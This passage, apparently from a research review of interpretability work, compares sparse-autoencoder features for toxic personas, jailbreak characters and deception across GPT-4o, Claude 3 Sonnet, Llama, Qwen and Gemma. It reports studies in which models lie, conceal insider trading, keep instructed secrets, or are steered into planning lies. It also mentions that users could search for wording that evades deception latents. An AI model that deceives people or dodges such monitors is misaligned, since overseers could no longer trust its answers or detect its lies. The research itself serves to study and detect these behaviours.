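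This is consistent with the paper, which describes its approach as interpreting models "through their data". If a sycophancy latent in Llama activates on a reply that Claude wrote, this shows only that Llama has a latent for sycophantic text. That would be true whether or not Claude had one, so the activation doesn't show that a sycophancy latent was active in Claude when it wrote the reply. The method could still be used in causal matching, to measure whether replies from a steered open model resemble published replies from a steered closed one.

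Even with access to a model's internals, a different model may interpret them less well than the model itself does. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned several models to describe latents of Llama 3.1 8B from their direction vectors. A language model then scored each description by its similarity to the latent's existing label. The table gives these scores, along with scores for descriptions of whole activation vectors, which measure how well the description predicts where the vector's direction is active. Both scales run up to 100.

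| Model writing the descriptions | SAE latents | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a map fitted between the two models' activations | 74 | 34 |

Llama 3.1 8B described its own internals better than Qwen or the much larger Llama did. Fitting a map in advance greatly improved the larger model's scores, so part of the gap came from the models' different coordinates. The results therefore show that another model needs a lot of help to read unfamiliar activations, not that the models have different features. Li and colleagues provided the target model's vectors and tens of thousands of training examples, while someone who has only Claude's replies has neither.

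### What limited cooperation would add

A developer wouldn't have to release its model or dictionary to make much better comparisons possible. Four arrangements would help in different ways.

| Arrangement | What it would allow | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Latent activations on an agreed text set | Co-activation with open latents, including random baselines | Tests on new text |
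| A hosted query service | Near-miss tests and possibly steering | Latents that the service doesn't cover |
| A random sample of latents | A fair estimate of the overall recurrence rate | Enough latents from rare families |
| Matching run by the developer | All the usual measures, including agreement between repeat runs | An independent check |

#### Activations on an agreed text set

The developer could run a public text corpus through its model and publish the latent activations for each passage. Researchers could then run open models on the same text and calculate co-activation directly. With up to 300 active latents per token, as in Sonnet's dictionaries, 10 million tokens would produce at most about 3 billion numbers, a manageable download.

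The text should include extra passages about deception, sycophancy and other families of interest, because a latent that fires once per million tokens would fire only about ten times in 10 million tokens of ordinary text. It should also include conversations, which Anthropic's published examples lack.

Publishing latent activations would reveal less than publishing the activation vectors. The dimension of those vectors would reveal the width of the residual stream and help outsiders estimate the model's size, which Anthropic withheld. The developer could also report activations by word instead of by token to avoid exposing its tokenizer.

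#### A hosted query service

With a query service, researchers would submit text and receive the activations of specified latents. This would suit the bridge protocol well because they could write new near misses after seeing the first results. If the service also allowed steering, they could compare its effects using the same prompts and the same judge.

*Golden Gate Claude* was a very limited service of this kind, offering one latent at a fixed setting for a single day. Goodfire's former API was less limited and worked with open Llama models. McDougall and colleagues provide the fully open Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for download, with a tutorial notebook and an online demo of safety-relevant features in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model.

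A service for a current model would carry some risk, since users could search for wording that avoids activating a deception or misuse latent. The developer could limit queries and vet users. Anthropic already vets outsiders for a different purpose. Its Cyber Verification Program gives qualifying security professionals access to advanced cyber capabilities with fewer automatic blocks. Goodfire set a closer precedent when it offered to share its removed latents with safety researchers on request, although that offer concerned an open model.

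#### A random sample of latents

A random sample would solve the selection problem for the dictionary as a whole. If researchers tested 400 randomly chosen working latents and half had a counterpart in an open model, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. The developer would have to publish every latent drawn, including the unintelligible ones, along with its activations on enough text to test for a match.

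A sample of this size would be of little use for rare families. If none of 300 random latents concerned deception, the family could still make up as much as 1% of the dictionary, or about 120,000 working latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary. The developer could instead find all the latents whose labels relate to deception, report their number, and publish a random sample of them. The result would depend on the labels, but it would let researchers estimate a recurrence rate for that family.

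#### Matching run by the developer

The developer discloses the least if outsiders send it their open dictionary, text set and code, and it runs the comparison internally and returns only the scores. It could also supply the same-model match rate by training a second dictionary on the closed model with a different seed.

The weakness is that outsiders would have to trust the result. They could reduce this problem by publishing the code and the cutoff for a match beforehand. They could also mix in decoys, such as open latents with their activations shuffled among the passages, without telling the developer which were decoys. If the decoys matched as often as the real latents, the scores would be meaningless.

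## Persona features in GPT-4o, Llama, Qwen and Gemma

The best-documented match between a closed dictionary and open ones concerns personas, the characters a model can adopt when it writes. OpenAI found latents in GPT-4o that make the model answer like a villain or a sarcastic adviser, and two outside teams found similar latents in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. All three teams looked for latents that change when fine-tuning makes a model misbehave, then tested them by steering. The match therefore rests on a shared method, with causal evidence in each model.

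### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples in one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, this version started with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money, whereas the original model started with freelance work.

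One explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character than from a helpful assistant, so training on it strengthens that kind of character, including its other behavior. If this is right, a dictionary should have latents for such characters, and fine-tuning on bad advice should make them more active.

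### The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (not the group behind *Towards Universality*) looked for these latents with a TopK SAE of 2.1 million latents. They trained it on the residual stream at the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, and then applied it to the chat model. The passages were 1,024 tokens long, compared with 64 for the GPT-4 dictionary. This probably helped, because many of the latents they found respond to the tone of a long passage rather than to particular words.

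The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each model's misalignment score was the share of its answers to 44 open-ended questions that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The search for the responsible latents had four steps:

1. Run the model on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and average each latent's activation over all the tokens.
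2. Rank the latents by how much their average rose across nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these, and keep the ten that raise the misalignment score most while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Read the texts on which those ten fire most strongly.

Each latent's number is its rank from step 2. Latent 10 had the strongest effect, raising the score from 0% to 57%. For comparison, fine-tuning on bad math, science, health or car advice gave scores of 56% to 71%, and insecure code gave 20%. The next three strongest latents raised the score to 43%, 38% and 23%. All three concern sarcasm: long passages of sarcastic bad advice, sarcasm in reported speech, and sarcastic fictional characters. The other six raised it to only 6% to 15%.

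On web text, latent 10 fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's examples include German airmen in the Second World War joking about firing on a crowd, and a schemer in Harry Potter fan fiction. On chat text, it fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. It responds most to those that give the model a rule-breaking character, such as "Do Anything Now" (DAN). The latent's peak activation separated these persona jailbreaks from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering with the latent made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent.

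Steering away from the latent almost eliminated misalignment in the model fine-tuned on insecure code, but reduced it less fully in the model fine-tuned on bad legal advice. The latent could also serve as an early warning, because its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. Steering GPT-4o toward the latent also made the model better at predicting the bad-advice datasets, which helps explain why fine-tuning on those datasets strengthens the latent.

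GPT-4o has several toxic and sarcastic persona latents, which are related but distinct. The decoder directions of the top four have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.02 to 0.33.

Which latent comes out on top also depends on the search. Dupre la Tour and Mossing replaced the ranking in step 2 with attribution, an estimate of how much each latent contributed to a particular answer. If a is the activation vector at a token, ā its average over many prompts, d the latent's decoder direction, and g the gradient of the loss on that answer, then

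attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

A latent's attribution is high when its direction is more present than usual and strengthening it would make the answer more likely. Researchers took a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts, and ranked latents by the difference in attribution between the two. More of the top 100 latents could steer the model toward or away from misalignment than with the earlier ranking. The strongest was a latent for provocative, extreme rhetoric, which fires on long political arguments and produced a 53% increase in misalignment. So even within one company, changing the method can change which latent ranks as the strongest.

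### Latents for the helpful assistant

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), by Tom Dupre la Tour, examines the other end of the ranking, the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. It tests whether strengthening one of them restores good behavior. The latent with the largest fall had the strongest effect. Steering with it brought both the misalignment score and the share of incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model.

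Dupre la Tour called this the "assistant persona" latent. On web text, it fires on practical explanatory writing, which Dupre la Tour compares to ChatGPT's usual tone. In conversations, it fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's message, a kind of token that the crosscoder and SharedSAE studies skipped. Positive steering made the answers clear and practical, while negative steering made them whimsical and abstract. Many of the other latents that restored good behavior concern giving advice or answering questions.

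The toxic and sarcastic latents can steer GPT-4o both toward and away from misalignment. Many of the best assistant latents can correct a misaligned model, but suppressing them in the original model does little to make it misaligned. Dupre la Tour concludes that the toxic and sarcastic latents drive misalignment, while the assistant latents protect against it.

### The search in Llama and Qwen

Arditi and Chen (2025) ran a similar search on the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*. They did this in May 2025 and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's work, so the two teams seem to have developed their methods largely in parallel.

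Their dictionaries have 131,072 latents each, with an average of 64 active per token. The training text was about 70% web and other pretraining text from The Pile, 30% conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 0.5% examples of insecure code and bad medical advice. After fine-tuning both models on bad medical advice, Arditi and Chen measured δ, the average change in the activation vector at the last token before the answer. They then scored each latent by the cosine similarity between δ and its decoder direction.

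From the 200 highest-scoring latents in each model, the researchers chose ten that seemed relevant to misalignment. They relied on Claude's labels and relevance ratings, and on how much each latent changed the model's answers to 32 two-option questions, such as whether to keep or return a lost wallet. The table groups the chosen latents by theme.

| Theme | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 11 | Qwen2.5 7B, layer 15 |
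|---|---|---|
| Villains and rule-breaking personas | "Uncensored" AI replies; "AntiGPT" prompts and other opposites; evil DAN prompts; step-by-step instructions, especially in villains' monologues | Fictional villains; mischievous characters |
| Sarcasm | None | Mock enthusiasm; dismissive or passive-aggressive remarks |
| Manipulation and deceit | Hidden persuasion; abusive relationships; scams | None |
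| Prejudice and cruelty | Discriminatory speech; supremacist and self-aggrandizing language | Prejudice; graphic violence; praise for harmful people or atrocities |
| Other | Deliberate nonsense | Hopelessness; climate change denial; code-injection attacks |

Steering with the evil DAN latent made Llama choose Hitler, Stalin and a serial killer as dinner guests. Steering with the latent for abusive relationships made it describe how it would rule the world by isolating anyone who disobeyed. Setting all ten latents to zero in the fine-tuned models significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers, though not to zero, and the answers stayed coherent.

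No single latent explains more than about 2% of the squared length of the change δ, because the highest cosine similarity in either model was 0.14. Many of the latents also became stronger, though by less, after fine-tuning on good medical advice. This surprised Arditi and Chen, who suggested, with very low confidence, that chat training normally suppresses these latents and that any further fine-tuning lets some of them return.

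In reply to a reader's question, they repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds. All ten Llama latents were in the top 200 every time. Of the ten Qwen latents, nine were in the top 200 in at least two runs, but only five in all three. The list is therefore fairly stable across fine-tuning seeds. These runs don't show whether the same latents would appear in a dictionary trained with another seed, and Paulo and Belrose found much disagreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds.

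Arditi and Chen listed several ways in which their method differed from OpenAI's:

- OpenAI trained its SAE on the base model and on pretraining text only, while theirs came from chat models and included conversations.
- The GPT-4o dictionary has 16 times as many latents, and OpenAI trained it on about 200 times as many tokens.
- OpenAI averaged activations over the whole prompt, and they used only the last token.

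Both teams found latents for persona jailbreaks and for traits such as sarcasm despite these differences, which is more convincing than agreement between identical searches. The training text does seem to affect the results. When Arditi and Chen trained another Llama SAE on pretraining text alone, they found substantially fewer latents relevant to misalignment. Leaving out only the examples of bad advice and insecure code made little difference. They consider these results preliminary, and OpenAI found its persona latents without chat data, perhaps because its dictionary was much larger.

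### The search in four open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, using Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2. It also repeated the search in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using Arditi and Chen's dictionaries.

For each model, they fine-tuned one copy on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and another on good advice about the same subject. They measured a latent's shift as the difference between its average activations in the two copies, which cancels out changes that any fine-tuning on the subject would cause, including the ones that had surprised Arditi and Chen. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for those trained on good advice.

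Most of the latents that shifted most had no obvious connection to alignment and tracked things like prompt structure. Among the rest, the same categories appeared in all four models. Harmful advice strengthened latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It weakened latents for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity, much as bad advice had weakened the assistant latents in GPT-4o.

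Strengthening the weakened latents had an effect similar to the one OpenAI had found. In the Llama model trained on harmful medical advice, strengthening a latent for claims about the assistant's role reduced misaligned answers from 23% to 2%. In Gemma 2, strengthening a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misaligned answers from 28% to 1%.

Vetter and colleagues searched for latents that cause misalignment by steering the original models with each of 126 candidates, chosen by their labels. Only 25 (20%) produced misaligned answers with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The table shows the strongest.

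| Model | Strongest latents | Misaligned answers when steered | Highest rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Megalomaniacal declarations; prescriptive views on gender | 36%; 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ends-justify-the-means reasoning | 16% | 27% |

The 62% for Gemma 3 is not directly comparable with the 57% for GPT-4o because Vetter and colleagues used eight questions with 30 answers each and a different grading scale.

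As a baseline, they steered Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen with 50 latents per model, drawn at random from the same pool of strongly shifted ones. At the best strength for each latent, the random ones produced misaligned answers 0.1% to 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the candidates. The candidates' averages are low because most had no effect, but the labels clearly helped find the ones that worked. There is no baseline for Gemma 3, which had the most striking result.

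Steering away from the effective latents also reduced misaligned answers, though unevenly. In Gemma 2, subtracting the megalomania latent reduced them to below 1% for all three subjects. In Gemma 3, subtracting the jailbreak persona latent reduced them from 35% to 5% after harmful medical advice, but only from 25% to 16% after harmful legal advice.

Three of the four effective Llama latents and one of the five effective Qwen latents were also on Arditi and Chen's lists. Both teams used the same dictionaries, so the overlap is evidence that the search is repeatable, but not that the latents recur in separately trained dictionaries. Labels for the same latent can vary. For example, Arditi and Chen's label for Llama latent 130,649 describes supremacist and self-aggrandizing language in extremist rhetoric, while Vetter and colleagues call it "propagandistic praise".

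#### Where the persona latents come from

To find the kind of text that might have produced these latents, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by the average activation of each of 23 effective latents. The top documents included descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic commentary on many subjects. Such text is common on the web, so models from different companies could easily learn similar latents from it. When Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini to give bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned "AntiGPT" and "DAN". Both are among the jailbreak characters that activate latents in Llama, which hints at the same shared source.

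Fine-tuning on the web documents did not reliably cause misalignment. When Vetter and colleagues turned the documents into questions and answers, the rate of misaligned answers still stayed below 5%, and many answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the documents, the rate reached 10% in Gemma 3. Examples based on the documents for Gemma 3's jailbreak persona produced 11% misaligned answers in Gemma 2, while examples based on random documents produced at most 4% in either model. The subject matter behind one model's latent can therefore influence another model, at least within the Gemma family.

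GPT-4o behaved like the open models in this respect, and the similarity does not depend on anyone's choice of labels. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed answers written by people, the toxic persona latent was not very active, and misalignment was negligible unless the model also became incoherent.

### How strong the match is

The closest counterparts are GPT-4o's toxic persona and Gemma 3's harmful jailbreak persona. Both fire on prompts that ask for an evil or unrestricted assistant, and on villains in web text. Each was the strongest latent in its search, and steering with either one produces an openly malicious character. Vetter and colleagues also describe the two as similar. But the teams collected examples from different texts, so it isn't known whether the latents fire on the same passages.

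The other models match GPT-4o less closely. Llama's evil DAN latent has a label much like the toxic persona's, yet it produced only 7% misaligned answers in Vetter and colleagues' test. None of the seven effective latents in Gemma 2 has a label about jailbreaks. One concerns emphatic calls for collective action. Judging by the labels, it is closer to the provocative latent that Dupre la Tour and Mossing found than to the toxic persona. The evidence is therefore better for a recurring family of persona latents than for one latent that recurs in every model.

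Some of the resemblance may come from how the researchers chose candidate features. OpenAI steered GPT-4o with 1,000 latents, then interpreted the most effective ones. Vetter and colleagues read the labels first and prioritized categories such as jailbreaks, deception and sarcasm because earlier work, including OpenAI's, had found them. This made their search likely to find those categories again.

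Arditi and Chen's hand-picked lists have no sarcasm latent for Llama and no jailbreak latent for Qwen, but Vetter and colleagues found a parody latent in the same Llama dictionary and two jailbreak latents in the same Qwen dictionary. Omissions from hand-picked lists can therefore be mistaken for differences between models. The random baseline partly addresses the objection to hand-picking, because it suggests that few of the strongly shifted latents with other kinds of label would have caused misalignment. To address the rest, researchers could steer with all 200 of the most shifted latents, or have someone sort the labels without knowing which model or fine-tuning produced them.

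The size of a latent's shift is also a poor predictor of its effect. Gemma 2's latent for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth by shift in all three subjects but produced only 10% misaligned answers. The megalomania latent ranked between 74th and 330th and produced 36%. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between the two measures in any model. Comparing only the most shifted latents in two models could therefore miss those that affect behavior most.

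Persona latents may not fully explain emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct and consistent. It reports that answers to the same question under the same persona become less stable. This could be one reason removing ten latents from Llama and Qwen did not eliminate misalignment. If so, two models could share persona latents but differ in how much of their misalignment those latents cause.

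The most serious gap is that no study has directly compared GPT-4o's latent with one in an open model. The transfer of an "evil" vector from Llama to Qwen involved only open models. Researchers outside OpenAI could make a partial comparison now, because the prompts behind the toxic persona's AUROC of 0.96 come from public collections and OpenAI published its instructions for identifying persona jailbreaks. They could run the same prompts through Gemma 3 and check whether its jailbreak persona separates them equally well, and how many unrelated latents also do so.

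## Deception features tested against lying behaviour

Researchers found persona latents by comparing models before and after their behavior changed, so the latents were tied to that behavior from the start. They usually find deception latents by searching for that theme. Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemma and Llama all contain latents whose labels mention deception, but it is much less clear whether these latents are active when a model lies or affect whether it lies.

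### Deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues list ten Sonnet latents under deception and social manipulation, and seven under power-seeking. The deception group includes latents for tricking people, institutions that mislead the public, and getting close to someone for an ulterior motive. The power-seeking group includes latents for betrayal by friends, villains' plots to take over the world, and the desire to seize power. The grouping is loose, since one of the ten deception latents responds to people expressing opinions and another to empathy with someone else's experience.

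The activating examples describe people and organizations, not Sonnet. A latent for biding time fires on a character waiting for the perfect moment for revenge and an army too weak to attack. One for manipulation fires on advice about regaining a boss's favor, and one for secrecy fires on covert operations and secret court orders.

Some of these latents also change Sonnet's behaviour. Setting the secrecy latent to five times its maximum activation led Sonnet to use a scratchpad, a space for thinking out loud, to plan how to lie to the user and keep a secret. A steering vector made from a few contrasting prompts did not usefully steer the model in this case.

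Another experiment started from a false statement that Sonnet makes without steering. When a user asks it to forget a word, it claims to have done so, although the word is still in the conversation and the model can't erase it. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas among those active just before this reply. Raising it to twice its maximum made Sonnet reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Amplifying a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. A search for "deception" would have missed both latents because their labels describe dilemmas and honesty.

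### Topic, signal and mechanism

Templeton and colleagues' warning about the difference between knowing about lies and telling them also applies to comparisons between models. At least three things could recur:

- A topic representation is active on text about deception, whoever is deceiving whom.
- A signal is active when the model itself is saying something that contradicts the information it has, and inactive when it gives a similar but honest answer.
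- A mechanism is part of the computation that produces the lie, so removing it should make the model lie less.

One latent could be a topic, a signal and a mechanism, but each requires different evidence. Activating examples are enough to establish a topic. Researchers have to compare a model's own lies with matched honest answers to establish a signal, and they have to suppress the latent and count the lies to establish a mechanism. Amplifying a latent until the model lies is weaker evidence of a mechanism, because a direction can push a model into lying even if the model's ordinary lies don't depend on it.

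The Sonnet examples clearly show that the latents respond to a topic. The secrecy experiment shows that one of these latents can cause lying, but not that it normally causes Sonnet's lies. The dilemma latent might be a signal of lying, but the evidence is a single prompt, and a request to forget something could activate the latent even if the reply were honest.

### Similar labels in open models

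Two studies name deception latents in open dictionaries. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents and Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) used the same Llama dictionary. The table groups some of the labels by theme. A dash means only that neither study names such a latent.

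| Theme | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemma Scope | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving others | Fooling, tricking or deceiving people | Deception and manipulation | Acts of deception and dishonesty |
| Betrayal | Double-crossing; friends turning on each other | Deception and betrayal | — |
| Misleading the public | Institutions misleading the public | Falsehoods in political speech; misinformation in news | — |
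| Concealment | Secrecy; biding time | Secrecy in interactions | Maintaining cover stories |
| Victims | Entities that are deceived | — | People falling for trickery |
| Methods | Influence and manipulation | — | Tactical deception and misdirection |

Deception features therefore recur in a closed model and two open ones, but they are matched only by their labels, which mainly describe topics.

### The Secret Agenda game

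DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players have hidden loyalties. They gave each model a transcript of five finished rounds and the start of a sixth, and told it that it was the secret Fascist Leader and would win if the other players elected it president. Two players then asked it directly whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbade lying, but no one enforced them. All 38 models tested lied at least once. In a version about snails and slugs, without the political terms, all six models tested also lied at least once.

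The researchers then checked the Gemma Scope latents on examples of these lies. Only the latent for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. Those for deception and betrayal, deception and manipulation, political falsehoods and misinformation were inactive on most examples. They also did not fire on selected transcripts from earlier research in which a simulated stock trader hides insider trading from its managers.

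One would expect this of topic latents. When the model falsely claims to be a Liberal who values openness, its speech is not about deception, and another player could say the same words honestly. The secrecy latent could be responding to the game's hidden roles rather than to the lie. Researchers would need to measure it on honest speeches from the same game to tell which.

#### Steering the game

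DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B in the snail and slug version, using Goodfire's dashboard. They adjusted more than 100 hand-picked latents for deception, scheming, concealment, identity and related themes, on a scale from −1 (full suppression) to +1 (full amplification). The model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs, and setting the tactical deception latent to either end of the scale did not stop the lie. By contrast, suppressing latents about bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

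An appendix reports three exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the text much less coherent. Amplifying a latent for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty admissions that resembled public apologies. Amplifying the latent for people falling for trickery was the only change that could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

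The study is a pilot with only 2 to 30 trials per model. The steering was done by hand, which makes a partial effect easy to miss. If suppressing a latent cut the rate of lying from 100% to 80%, the model would still lie in all of five trials about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The prompt also tells the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the lies are closer to bluffing on request than to deceiving a user spontaneously.

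DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that latents for lying might be so closely tied to the model's basic functions that suppressing them breaks the game. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three latents in Qwen3-1.7B, none of them about lying. Suppressing any one of them left the model's recipes intact, but suppressing all three filled the recipes with placeholder text. Incoherence after suppressing several latents together is therefore poor evidence that they are related to lying.

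They also found that a latent's effect can differ from what its label suggests. One Qwen latent fires most strongly on disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strongly amplifying the latent cut this to 0%, and at half that strength some answers took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher. A deception latent could also behave unexpectedly, so testing only the two ends of the steering scale can miss its effects in between.

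#### The insider-trading test

DeLeeuw and colleagues got a more positive result when they ignored the labels. They gave a 70B Llama model 149 prompts that invited insider trading, and sorted the responses into those that made the trade, those that found a trade but didn't make it, and refusals. They plotted SAE activations from Goodfire dictionaries for both the 8B and 70B models, and the responses that made the trade formed different clusters from the refusals.

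However, this test compares trading with refusing, not lying with telling the truth. The latents that best separated the groups in the 8B dictionary concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. The clusters may therefore reflect the subject and format of the responses. The clusters are evidence that latents can distinguish kinds of behavior without relevant labels, but not that latents can detect deception.

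### Latents that do affect honesty

Berg and colleagues got a different result with the same Llama dictionary. One of their six main latents has the same label as the tactical deception latent that failed in the game. They asked the model to focus continuously on its own focus, then asked it to say honestly whether it was conscious. In each trial they steered with two to four deception and roleplay latents together. The model said it was conscious in 96% of trials with the latents suppressed and 16% with them amplified.

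They argue that the model may be roleplaying when it denies being conscious, not when it claims to be. But no one can check which answer is true, so this experiment can't show whether the latents affect honesty. Their second experiment, which is more useful, applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to attract common misconceptions. The average truthfulness score was 0.44 with the latents suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and the score was higher with suppression in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.

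This is good evidence that the latents can influence whether Llama's answers are true. It is weaker evidence about lying, because a model can repeat a misconception without representing the correct answer. The reported comparison is also between suppression and amplification, so the gap could come mostly from amplification making answers worse. Steering unrelated latents by the same amount would show how much of the gap depends on deception.

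The two Llama studies don't necessarily conflict. Berg and colleagues combined several latents, kept steering strengths between −0.6 and +0.6, and averaged over hundreds of questions, so they could detect a shift that would not show up in a few games. Steering might also change answers to ordinary questions yet be too weak to overcome an explicit instruction to win.

#### Keeping a secret in Qwen

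*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) reports the strongest effect of suppression. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input instead of rebuilding a single activation vector. Lim and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 100 prompts in which a user asks for a secret word that the model has to keep hidden. They traced connections from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" to the output and kept 112 features that could reverse the model's response.

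Suppressing the ten most common features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Suppressing only two of them, for confidentiality and for obscuring information, had the same effect, while suppressing pairs of the other common features worked only 45.8% of the time on average. Amplifying all ten was much less effective, making the model withhold the word in only 21% of the cases where it had revealed it. It also made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it.

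This is evidence of a mechanism for keeping a secret on instruction, not necessarily for lying. Lim and colleagues counted any response that withheld the word as deceptive, so an open refusal to share it would also count. They selected the features for their ability to reverse responses to this kind of prompt, so the perfect score may not carry over to other situations. They also suppressed the features strongly, subtracting five times a feature's activation, which takes it to minus four times its original value instead of zero.

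Still, among the deception features, those for secrecy have the most consistent evidence. Amplifying a secrecy latent made Sonnet plan a lie, suppressing secrecy features made Qwen reveal a word, and Gemma's secrecy latent was the only one in its group to fire reliably during the game.

### Detecting different kinds of lie

Researchers can detect lies without labelling latents first. They can train a probe on all of a dictionary's latents, and training then determines which ones are useful. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) did this in *Beyond Liars' Bench* with a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 latents for layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B. They trained one probe on the latents and another on the original activations (called dense because most of their values are nonzero), using 1,000 examples that covered fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They tested both on four other kinds of lie. The table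 gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for logistic regression, their simplest probe.

| What the model lies about | Dense activations | SAE latents | SAE latents, trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its identity, for example claiming to be human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Knowing the user's gender, which it was trained to keep secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question, in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
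| Knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

The probe on SAE latents did about as well as the probe on dense activations, so the decomposition kept most of the relevant information but didn't make it easier to use. Neither probe worked well on new kinds of lie. On denials of hazardous knowledge, both did worse than chance, which means they tended to score honest answers as more deceptive. This reversal was stronger in Mistral Small 3.1 24B, where a dense probe scored 0.13 at a similar depth.

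The last column shows that the activations contain information about each kind of lie. Moustafa and colleagues got these scores by training on half of each test set and testing on the other half. They also read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive, so the training examples alone don't explain the gap between the columns. Even so, the results suggest several signals, or one signal mixed with a lot of context, rather than a single deception latent active in every lie.

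The type of lie in the training data also mattered, but not consistently. In the deeper of two Mistral layers, training on fabrications worked best for detecting lies about identity, while training on omissions worked best in both harmful contexts. Training on all three types together never worked best. Moustafa and colleagues did not run significance tests, so small differences may be noise.

A good deception detector may also be a poor tool for steering. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared two ways of finding a deception direction in Llama 3.1 8B. Logistic regression was better for detecting deception, while the difference between the average deceptive and honest activations was better for steering. The best layer for steering could be much earlier than the best layer for detection. A model can therefore have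 one direction that signals deception and another that helps produce it, and one could recur in another model without the other.

### Which of the three recurs

There is good evidence that Sonnet, Gemma and Llama all have features related to deception. Sonnet's published examples show that it represents many kinds of deception, and dictionaries for Gemma and Llama contain similar labels. Researchers could strengthen this evidence with little effort by comparing the features' examples as well as their labels.

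The evidence for a signal of lying comes only from probes on open models. Moustafa and colleagues detected particular kinds of lie in Gemma, and the probe in *Rift* transferred from Qwen to other model families. No latent with a deception label has been shown to distinguish a model's own lies from matched honest answers in any open or closed model. One of Bajwa and Poesio's test sets would be suitable for testing this, because it pairs honest and deceptive examples that have exactly the same answer, and only the information in the scenario makes one of them a lie. A topic latent that responds only to the words of the answer would score both the same.

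The evidence for a mechanism is mixed. Steering with latents for secrecy or honesty changed what Sonnet said, and deception latents affected Llama's truthfulness. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened manipulation latents in several open models. But only the Qwen experiment showed that suppressing such features reliably stops a behavior, which was keeping a secret as instructed. No published test suppresses the deception latents in Sonnet and counts how often the model still lies. Anthropic could run this test with random latents as a control and publish only the lying rates, and outsiders could repeat it on open models.

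## Sycophancy and code-vulnerability features

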